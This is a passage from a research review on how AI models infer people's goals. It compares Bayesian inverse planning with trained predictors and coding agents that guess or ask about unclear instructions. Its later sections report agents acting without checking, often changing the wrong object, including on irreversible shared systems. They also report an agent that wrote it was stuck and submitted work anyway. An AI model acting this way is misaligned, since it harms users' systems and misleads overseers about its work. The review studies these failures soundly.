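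These likelihoods are for actions, though, and the people in the episodes are simulated. The score also counts only which answer has the higher probability, so a system that assigns the right answer a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one that assigns it 99%. A high score therefore does not show that the likelihoods are accurate. To correct utterance likelihoods in the same way, researchers would need a small model trained on real requests. The user models in *Flipping the Dialogue* are a possible starting point, if the small and large models divide text into the same tokens.

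### Limiting the evidence to what each person knows

An accurate utterance likelihood can still mislead an assistant that is wrong about what the speaker knows. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. Her words are the same whether she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, in which case she was trying to help, or on the table, in which case she was probably misleading him.

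For each person, PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what they saw, did, said and heard. It starts from AutoToM's score for each possible explanation and multiplies it by a factor above 1 if evidence available to the relevant person supports the explanation, below 1 if that evidence contradicts it, and exactly 1 if evidence is missing. It records that a person made a statement without assuming the statement is true.

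The test of the records used four versions of each of 50 stories. In every version, a person sees an object in one place and somebody then moves it. The versions differ in where the object goes and whether the person sees the move. When the person did not see the move, PIP-ToM identified the person's belief correctly 99% of the time, compared with 22% for PIP-ToM without the separate records. All 78 errors made without the records in these cases gave the object's real location, which the person could not have known. PIP-ToM got all four versions right for 96% of the stories, compared with 18% for AutoToM. Every system tested almost always identified the object's real location correctly.

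CLIPS avoids this problem because both players in its gridworld can see the whole map. In a house, a speaker may ask for the red key without knowing that there is a second one in a drawer, and the assistant should score the sentence against a plan that uses only the key the speaker knows about. To help with this, PIP-ToM would need a reliable account of who saw what. Liao and colleagues have not tested how errors in that account affect PIP-ToM, and they expect new kinds of question to need additional rules. Their tests used simulated households and written stories, so the results do not show whether the adjusted scores match how real people talk.

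Liao and colleagues call their adjustments "calibration", but they write that the resulting scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. When they raised all the factors to a power, as in the three-goal example, powers of 0.75 and 1.25 changed average accuracy on two benchmarks by at most two percentage points. A multiple-choice score can stay almost the same under such a change because it depends only on which answer ranks first. An assistant's choice between a key for one goal and a door that serves two also depends on how much more probable one goal is than another.

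## Explicit inference and direct prediction compared

CLIPS and its successors use language models to supply numbers for a Bayesian calculation. A simpler design is to skip the calculation and have a language model name the person's goal directly. GPT-4V did this badly in the CLIPS gridworld, but language models have improved a lot since 2023, and researchers have found a way to train small ones to do this.

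### Learning to infer in one pass

The training method comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*. The trained model reads a record of what a person has done so far and writes a short list of possible goals with probabilities, without running a planner. To learn this, it repeats four steps on many recorded episodes:

1. The model proposes several goals and gives each one a probability. It proposed two goals at a time in a gridworld and ten in a simulated home.
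2. A separate program scores each goal by how probable it makes the person's actions. In the gridworld this was a planner, and in the home it was a large language model, which also judged how plausible the goal was in the first place.
3. A formula combines the scores and the model's probabilities into a single reward.
4. The model produces 32 such answers for the same moment, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely in future.

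Nobody has to label the episodes with the person's true goal, because the reward depends only on how well the proposed goals explain the actions. The formula is

R = Σ qᵢ · ln Lᵢ − Σ qᵢ · ln qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i, and Lᵢ is the goal's prior multiplied by the likelihood of the actions. The first sum favours goals that explain the behaviour well. The rest is the entropy of the model's answer, which is largest when the probabilities are equal.

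Suppose the model lists two goals, with L = 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

| Probabilities the model gives | Reward without the entropy term | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 75% and 25% | −0.79 | −0.22 |
| 50% and 50% | −1.06 | −0.37 |

Without the entropy term, the model would get the highest reward by assigning 100% to the first goal. With the term, it does best by assigning 75% and 25%, the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for these two goals. Following Bayes' rule also maximises the reward for any other list of different goals. The highest possible reward for a list is ln(Σ Lᵢ), so the model also does better if it finds goals that explain more of the behaviour. AutoToM's score subtracts the entropy instead, which is how a confident mistake came to score higher.

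This method moves most of the cost of inference into training. The household training data had 968 time steps. With 32 answers per step, ten goals per answer and 20 passes through the data, the scoring model had to judge up to

968 × 32 × 10 × 20 ≈ 6.2 million

goals, some of them repeats. After that, the assistant needs only one answer from a small model at each step, however many goals are possible. But the training covers one kind of world, and a model trained this way probably needs new episodes and more training for each new one, much as an explicit planner needs a new world model.

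### Answering questions about goals

Zhang and colleagues first tested the trained models on questions with two possible answers. In the gridworld, a simulated person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and the model had to predict, for example, which object the person would pick up next. For the household setting, they used the 600 questions from MMToM-QA.

The comparison included AutoToM and ThoughtTracing, two explicit methods that use a language model in place of a planner. ThoughtTracing, a 2025 method, keeps several hypotheses about a person's mind and updates them as evidence arrives. Guessing would score 50%.

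| System | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 37.7% | 34.8% |
| Same model, trained with MindZero | 95.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 50.7% | 73.5% |
| ThoughtTracing using GPT-5.2 | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| AutoToM using GPT-5.2 | 57.3% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| ThoughtTracing using Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 72.3% |
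| AutoToM using Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% | 60.8% |

The small models had 4 billion parameters in the gridworld and 3 billion in the household test. Training raised the accuracy of both from below chance to well above that of most of the large models. The trained household model used about 4 trillion arithmetic operations per question, while AutoToM used 23 trillion with the same small model and answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

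The best household score, however, came from explicit inference. AutoToM raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 13 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 11.5. Some of that gain may come from spending longer on each question, since extended reasoning alone raised GPT-5.2's score by 8.5 points. With GPT-5.2, AutoToM scored 3 points higher than extended reasoning, a difference of 18 questions out of 600.

The gridworld result is harder to interpret because the planner that supplied the training rewards was not run directly on the test episodes, which would have been the most obvious comparison. Eight objects make only 28 pairs, so the planner could have scored all of them, and its results would have shown how much accuracy the trained model gives up for speed. The explicit methods in the table instead relied on language models to judge how likely each move was, and Gemini 3 Flash did worse with AutoToM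 than without it.

### Helping while the person acts

In a second set of tests, an assistant had to infer the goal at every step and help the simulated person finish sooner. The table shows the speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

| How the assistant inferred the goal | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
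| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, trained with MindZero | 23.0% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no help in the gridworld because their guesses kept changing. The assistant turned towards one object, then another, and the task ended before it had picked anything up. An assistant that sticks with a moderately good guess can be more useful than one that has a better guess at each moment but changes it too often to finish acting on it.

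These results overstate the difference between the trained model and the large ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended reasoning, because an assistant has to respond quickly. In the gridworld, they told only the trained model that the person always picks up the nearer object first. The tests covered only 20 gridworld and 16 household episodes. In the household, where the conditions were more even, Gemini 3 Flash came within two points of the trained model.

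The researchers left AutoToM and ThoughtTracing out of the assistance tests because both were too slow. With GPT-4o, AutoToM had achieved a 27.7% speedup in its own household test, which is higher than any figure in the table, although the episodes were different. The tests therefore show that one-pass inference is practical, but not that it helps more than explicit inference would on a fast enough computer. The household assistant was also partly explicit. It used a particle filter to carry goals from one step to the next and a conventional planner to choose how to help.

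Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the training method one at a time to see which ones mattered in the household:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| No judgment of whether a goal is plausible | 17.0% |
| One goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

The plausibility judgment stops the model from proposing goals so broad that almost any action looks sensible, such as a goal that includes every object in the apartment. A model rewarded only for explaining actions learns to propose such goals. Removing the parts that keep the model uncertain caused larger losses. Without the entropy term, the model settled on one goal too early and lost nearly three-quarters of the speedup. This result is the most direct evidence in these studies that tracking uncertainty makes an assistant more useful.

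Training did not work well for every model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model could not write its goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on sample answers from a larger untrained model. It learned the format but apparently also learned to imitate the samples' poor quality. Its final speedup was only 4.3%.

Twelve university students also did four of the household tasks through a computer interface. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained model, 19.7% with the trained one and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model beat the untrained version on all four tasks, so the improvement in simulation seems to carry over to real people. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.24), but their standard errors reflect the variation between only four task averages, so the study could easily have missed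 a real difference.

Neither the simulated people nor the students gave the assistant any instructions. MindZero learned to explain actions, and extending it to speech would require also rewarding it for explaining words. The scoring program would then need an utterance likelihood, which would have the same overconfidence problems that affect CLIPS.

### Whether the skill transfers

Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for the gridworld and the household, and tested each in the kind of world it was trained on. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that such a model would do well elsewhere. Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on stories and conversations about who knows or believes what.

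Training raised the model's score from 27% to 91.5% on one set of questions and from 44% to 83% on another, both of the kinds it was trained on. On a set of stories not used in training, the model scored 59% before this training, and seven versions trained on different mixtures of questions scored between 57% and 62%. One version's score fell from 27% to 14.5% on questions from a set it was not trained on.

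The pattern of correct answers was also suspicious. One version was trained on questions with up to three levels of belief ("Where does Anna think Ben thinks the ball is?" has two). It then scored 73% on one-level questions and 94% on four-level questions, which should be the hardest. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned statistical patterns in how the questions were written.

Their model was rewarded for choosing the right answer, while MindZero is rewarded for finding a goal that explains the behaviour, which leaves fewer shortcuts. The trained household model also worked with real people and in an apartment it had not trained in. But the task types and the list of objects stayed the same, so this is a much smaller change than moving from a kitchen to an office.

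### Using evidence as it accumulates

An assistant has to revise its guess about a person's goal as the person acts. Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models can do this without training for the task, using the same problems used for the landmark method described earlier. The problems came from four PDDL domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with robots. The models received the full world model, a list of between 2 and about 20 candidate goals, and from 10% to 100% of the person's actions.

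| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

The figures measure how often the true goal was among those the method ranked joint first, which favours methods that name many goals. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3. Picking one of the named goals at random would have been right 28% of the time with GPT-OSS and 39% with the landmark method. Given all the actions, GPT-OSS did slightly better on this measure too, at 94% against 89%.

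GPT-4o identified the goal about as often from a tenth of the actions as from all of them, although a complete plan almost always contained enough information to do so. An assistant like this would begin with a reasonable guess and then fail to correct it. In the container domain, where plans averaged 52 actions, its accuracy fell from 36% to 25% as it saw more of the plan.

The models' explanations suggest several causes. GPT-4o sometimes claimed that no goal mentioned a particular block when several did, and it tended to favour the first goals on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing steps but settled on an answer too early, and in one problem it worked out the wrong final stack even though it had every action. Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing usable. In some cases it described the observed actions as impossible because the steps between them were missing. The prompt given to all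 three models did not mention that steps could be missing.

The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that a model's explanation could not sway its scores, but it also prevented the model from using the explanation to work out the scores. They leave open whether the reverse order would help.

GPT-OSS generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, although all three had to answer in the same format. GPT-OSS probably spent most of its extra tokens reasoning before giving any scores, which would explain how a small open model beat the strongest model OpenAI offered at the time. If so, the study shows that language models need enough tokens to reason through a long series of actions, which is a much less serious limitation than being unable to use the evidence at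 all.

### Games without instructions

Newer models have made rapid progress on a related problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of small grid games without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

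ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The last two scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup a model keeps only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, so memory mattered more than the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our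 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6.

This casts doubt on the scores of zero for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in the MindZero gridworld. The prompt included the person's path so far but not the models' previous guesses, and the models' main problem was that their guesses kept changing. Including the previous guesses in the prompt might have prevented much of this.

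The ARC-AGI-3 scores make several older baselines obsolete as evidence about current models. These include GPT-4V in the CLIPS test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the game-show stories, GPT-4o in the tests of AutoToM, and o3 in the mazes with reusable keys. Trouble reading a small grid or following an unfamiliar rule in 2023 or 2025 is weak evidence about a model that can now work out the rules of a new game for itself. Even GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which this year's studies use for direct prediction, predate most of the improvement.

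These scores don't show that current models would beat CLIPS, though. A player can experiment to work out a game's goal, and the game signals when a level is complete. An assistant has to infer a person's goal when several may be plausible, and it usually can't experiment. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic notes for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it also wrote its own planners. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Together these programs form a world model and a planner, which researchers had to build by hand for CLIPS. A system that predicts goals directly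 may therefore end up planning explicitly when the problem calls for it, but with a world model that nobody has specified in advance or checked.

### Accuracy, speed and uncertainty

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) compares a learned predictor with an actual inverse planner, using simulated people who each walk to one of 24 places. The people wrongly believed that some of the places were closed. A neural network learned to predict the destination in one pass from the current route and the person's earlier trips. The inverse planner combined how often the person had visited each place with the Boltzmann formula for each step. Neither method used a language model.

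| Share of the route observed | Learned predictor | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The learned predictor's lead in the middle of the route was 7 to 12 of the 480 test episodes, so the two methods were about equal there. The planner did much better at the end. Part of that gap came from the network's design, which averaged over the whole route and so reduced the influence of the final position. The planner also had an advantage it would lack on a real street, because the simulated people took nearly the shortest route, which matched an assumption built into the planner.

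Explicit planning is most accurate when its model of the world and the person is right and there is plenty of evidence. Early in an episode, when an assistant can help most, knowing what people usually want matters more, and learned models can learn that from data. If nobody has a good model of the person, the planner's advantage may disappear.

Speed and computation depend on the world as well as the method. Language models are slower in a small world with a PDDL description, where the landmark method took a few seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds, and GPT-OSS, running on a local machine, took between 98 and 134. In the household, where explicit methods need many language model calls, the model trained with MindZero needed less than a fifth of the computation of the 235-billion-parameter model and helped more. In the construction study, Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small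 language model to limit delays, and their robot updated the goal probabilities only every second turn.

The evidence is weakest on how well each approach handles uncertainty. Bayes' rule gives a planner's probabilities a clear meaning, but they can still be badly wrong if the planner's assumptions are wrong. MindZero's reward pushes the model towards the same probabilities, and the drop in speedup without the entropy term shows that this helps. The untrained models did worse. GPT-5.4 committed to one goal too early, and GPT-5.2 switched between goals at every step. However, a larger speedup doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gusmão and colleagues report how often goals given a probability of, say, 80% turned out to be correct, although both had the data to calculate it.

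## End-to-end agents given real instructions

A language model that names a person's goal in one pass at least produces a goal that people can read. An end-to-end agent skips that step and acts directly on the instruction and whatever it can observe. Commercial coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

### From instruction to action

These agents consist of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model's commands. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe the loop they share. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Suppose a programmer types "Delete the old login page and make sure the site still works." The agent might go through these steps:

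1. It searches the project for login pages and finds two, login-v1 and login-legacy.
2. It deletes login-legacy.
3. It runs the project's tests. One fails because another page links to the deleted file.
4. It repairs the link, runs the tests again and reports that it has finished.

The agent infers the goal between steps 1 and 2, when it decides which page the programmer meant. It may write "probably the legacy one" in its reasoning, or write nothing. It could also have asked the programmer.

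*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) puts this formally. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats the user's intent as hidden and has the agent choose its next action from the latest message u and the history h alone:

a ~ M(a | u, h)

M is the language model, and ~ means that the action is drawn from the model's probabilities. Unlike an inverse planner, the agent never explicitly calculates P(g | u, h), the probability of each goal. Training may have produced something equivalent inside the network, but there is no list of goals with probabilities for a person to read or another program to use. The advantage is that nobody has to write a list of goals or a world model, or run a planner for every candidate goal.

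### How far these agents reach

End-to-end agents have gone furthest in software. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude also led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. By "led", Anthropic means that Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervised. Both figures measure how much work Claude did, not how often it understood a request the first time.

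Scale Labs, which runs public rankings of AI models, lists top scores on standard tests of 99.4% for long programming tasks and 88.1% for tasks that require using other programs' tools. The top score on its Remote Labor Index, which covers real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, is 21.25%, up from 2.5% when the index was released. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. Some of the remaining failures probably come from a lack of skill, such as poor drawing, and have little to do with misunderstanding the client.

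Household help has been harder. *PARTNR* (2024) is a benchmark of 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, with instructions in ordinary language. People working with a language model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone, so a person needed fewer steps without the model's help.

The models in that test are two years old. In the MindZero study, Gemini 3 Flash did help students work faster, but the tasks were different and a conventional planner chose the actions. PARTNR also states its tasks in words, so the pairs may have lost more time to poor coordination than to mistaken goals.

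### Why the software agents succeed

Part of the answer is that programmers write a lot down. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *AM-Bench* by making parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks vague or leaving them out. They ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. In one task, the full instruction asks for a count of the lines in a file. The vague version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing identifies the file but not what to produce.

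| What the instruction lacked | Completed the task | Completed it within the rules | Estimate if somebody had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

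Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test, so a run that stopped to ask one usually counted as incomplete. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the same system's average result on the full instruction.

Success fell from 76.5% to 12.5% when the goal was missing from the text, so the agents had learned most of what they knew about the goal by reading it. Following a stated goal is useful but involves little inference. The test was also harsh, since no person could have known that the user wanted a line count, and an inverse planner could have inferred it only by watching the user act.

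Software results are also easy to check. An agent can run the tests, see what failed and try again without knowing why anyone wants the feature. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* advises programmers to give such agents targets that a program can measure, such as a page's loading time, and to avoid "vague, wooly goals". A check shows only whether the agent met the condition that somebody thought to test. When the instruction left out the user's rules, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full instruction, but every completed run broke at least one of the missing rules.

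End-to-end agents come closest to inferring a hidden goal when they use broad knowledge of what people usually want, which acts as a prior. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from tasks that models could otherwise do. When the missing detail was background that an experienced worker would know, Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 91.7% of the tool-use tasks without asking anything. Success fell to 36.7% when the missing detail was a requirement such as a threshold or a time limit. An agent can use convention to work out which tool a company normally uses for a job, but not whether a particular manager ranks "top customers" by revenue or by number of orders.

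Some of what looks like inference may also be recall of training data. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) removed details from 500 bug reports from public software projects and found that one model, Qwen 3 Coder, filled in key details from its own knowledge. Its training data may have included the same projects.

The agents can also ask the user for the goal instead of inferring it. But to know when to ask, an agent has to notice that the instruction fits more than one goal, which is the most important part of goal inference when instructions are incomplete.

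### How often agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task contains three to five gaps that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defines "quick". A simulated colleague supplies the missing detail if the agent asks about it. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

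Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing details. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

These scores are low partly because missing a single gap can fail the task. Claude's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four gaps each. If it noticed each gap independently, it would notice all four in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score.

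Models have improved quickly since that study. The table shows selected entries from the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, which combines both kinds of task.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
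| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |

The ranking doesn't label the score, but the figures for the two oldest GPT models match the percentage of tasks they solved in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the original test, so a change in the test may explain part of the rise but can't explain most of it.

In real life, though, an assistant usually gets one attempt. If attempts were independent, a score of 79.7% over three attempts would mean about 41% on each, and noticing about 80% of the gaps. The single-attempt figure is probably higher, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Even so, the best agents may miss a fair number of gaps.

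The harness also has a large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested commercial products on HiL-Bench tasks with default settings. Claude Code solved 3% using Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex solved 7% using GPT-5.5. Both models score about 40 in the ranking, where the research harness tells them that a knowledgeable person is available. The products had tools for asking questions, but some discouraged or prevented their use once the agent had started writing code. With stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

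AM-Bench supports the same conclusion. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs with the fourth.

Agents also respond to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in 300 trials when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy. The answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so with the busy user it asked less than half as many questions and still gained about two-thirds as much.

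A model can also ask about the wrong thing. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models a person's plan and had them ask questions to uncover the person's true goals. Fewer than 20% of the questions from one model, Qwen, were purely about clarifying goals. This test is closer to inverse planning than the others because the model receives the person's intended actions as well as their words.

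### When agents guess

Ji and colleagues studied what happens when agents act on unclear instructions. They used 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a software project), and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. Some versions identified the exact object to change, while others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The agents could act without approval.

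When the instruction named the object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of cases. The agents usually picked something plausible from the surrounding files without checking. They asked for clarification in anywhere from 1.7% of all runs, for DeepSeek-V4, to 44.5%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Most of these models were small, and all were older than the leaders in the HiL-Bench ranking, so current agents may guess less often.

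In ordinary use, people catch many of the errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

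A programmer can therefore often correct a wrong guess with one sentence, such as "No, the other page." Unlike CLIPS, an end-to-end agent can interpret such a correction, which may contribute as much to its success as the accuracy of its first guesses.

### What an explicit goal belief would add

An explicit system can show the user how probable it considers each goal. If it gives one goal 63% and another 32%, the user can see that it is uncertain and which goals it is deciding between. In CLIPS, the probabilities a user would see also determine the action. An end-to-end agent can write a similar list when prompted, but the list doesn't necessarily determine what it does. Trinh and colleagues classified the errors in HiL-Bench and found that in 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had written that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

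Explicit probabilities also let an assistant weigh the cost of being wrong. CLIPS did this when it opened the door that kept two gems within reach. The same reasoning gives a rule for when to ask:

ask if P(wrong) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of deleting the wrong branch, and answering a question takes the programmer five minutes. If the branch is a private copy that takes ten minutes to restore, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so the agent should guess. If other people depend on the branch and restoring it takes ten hours, guessing wastes three hours on average, so the agent should ask.

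The agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared system and been impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). The danger in real use may be limited for now, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible.

CLIPS had the goal probabilities required by the rule for asking questions, but it did not use the rule either because it could not ask any.

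### Training agents to ask

The main reply to these arguments is that agents can learn the same behaviour without an explicit belief. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and penalising it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing gaps.

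*CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar result on short requests. Its trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of vague requests. Across both vague and clear requests, it correctly chose whether to ask 84% of the time.

Such training teaches a rule for asking, but the reward determines which rule. Under the reward for individual questions in HiL-Bench, a question with probability p of addressing a real gap is worth asking if

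0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.25

The reward at the end of the task lowers this threshold somewhat. Neither reward depends on how much harm a mistake does, so neither trains the model to be more careful with a shared system than with a private copy. Trainers could include that harm in the reward, but someone would have to estimate it for each task.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes closer to explicit inference. It trains an agent by rewarding questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, so the agent can later ask questions without calculating that reduction each time. But reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. Asking whether a user prefers blue or green buttons can remove as much uncertainty as asking which database to delete, even though a wrong guess about the database would do much more harm.

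Users also have to be able to answer an agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details affect the success of programming tasks and which users can supply. It warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

### Hybrids

Some systems keep the language-model agent and add an explicit belief about what the user wants. *Value of Information* (2026) does this in four steps:

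1. The language model considers a set of hidden factors that could matter to the user and gives each a probability.
2. For each possible question, which must have a fixed set of answers, it predicts how the user would answer under each factor.
3. For each answer, it estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given that answer.
4. The system calculates how much better its decision would be on average after the answer, and uses this to decide whether to ask.

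Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and the agent assigns a 60% chance that price matters most to the user and a 40% chance that quiet does. A suitable hotel is worth 10 points and an unsuitable one is worth 0. If the agent books the cheap hotel without asking, the expected value is 6 points. Asking a question that reveals which matters most raises this to 10, so the agent should ask when the interruption subtracts less than 4 points.

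*BALAR* (2026) also chooses questions to reduce uncertainty, but it can add possibilities to its list during the conversation. In its main example, a patient mentions headaches, and the system asks questions in everyday language to try to work out the relevant medical facts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which cites CLIPS, also applies the value of information to assistants.

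These hybrids work in domains that nobody has modelled in PDDL. Ma and colleagues' second assistant, which ranks possible goals without calculating probabilities, is another example.

The hybrids still depend on the language model's estimates. In *Value of Information*, the model outputs new probabilities after each answer, whereas CLIPS would calculate them from a fixed likelihood. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities stated in separate chats often contradict each other. An error of this kind could make a useless question look valuable, or a useful one look not worth asking. If the hotel agent wrongly put the chance that price matters most at 95%, a question would seem worth only half a point, and the agent would book the cheap hotel without asking.

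*Value of Information* and *BALAR* also learn about the user through conversation, not from the user's actions, which are the only evidence MindZero's household assistant uses.
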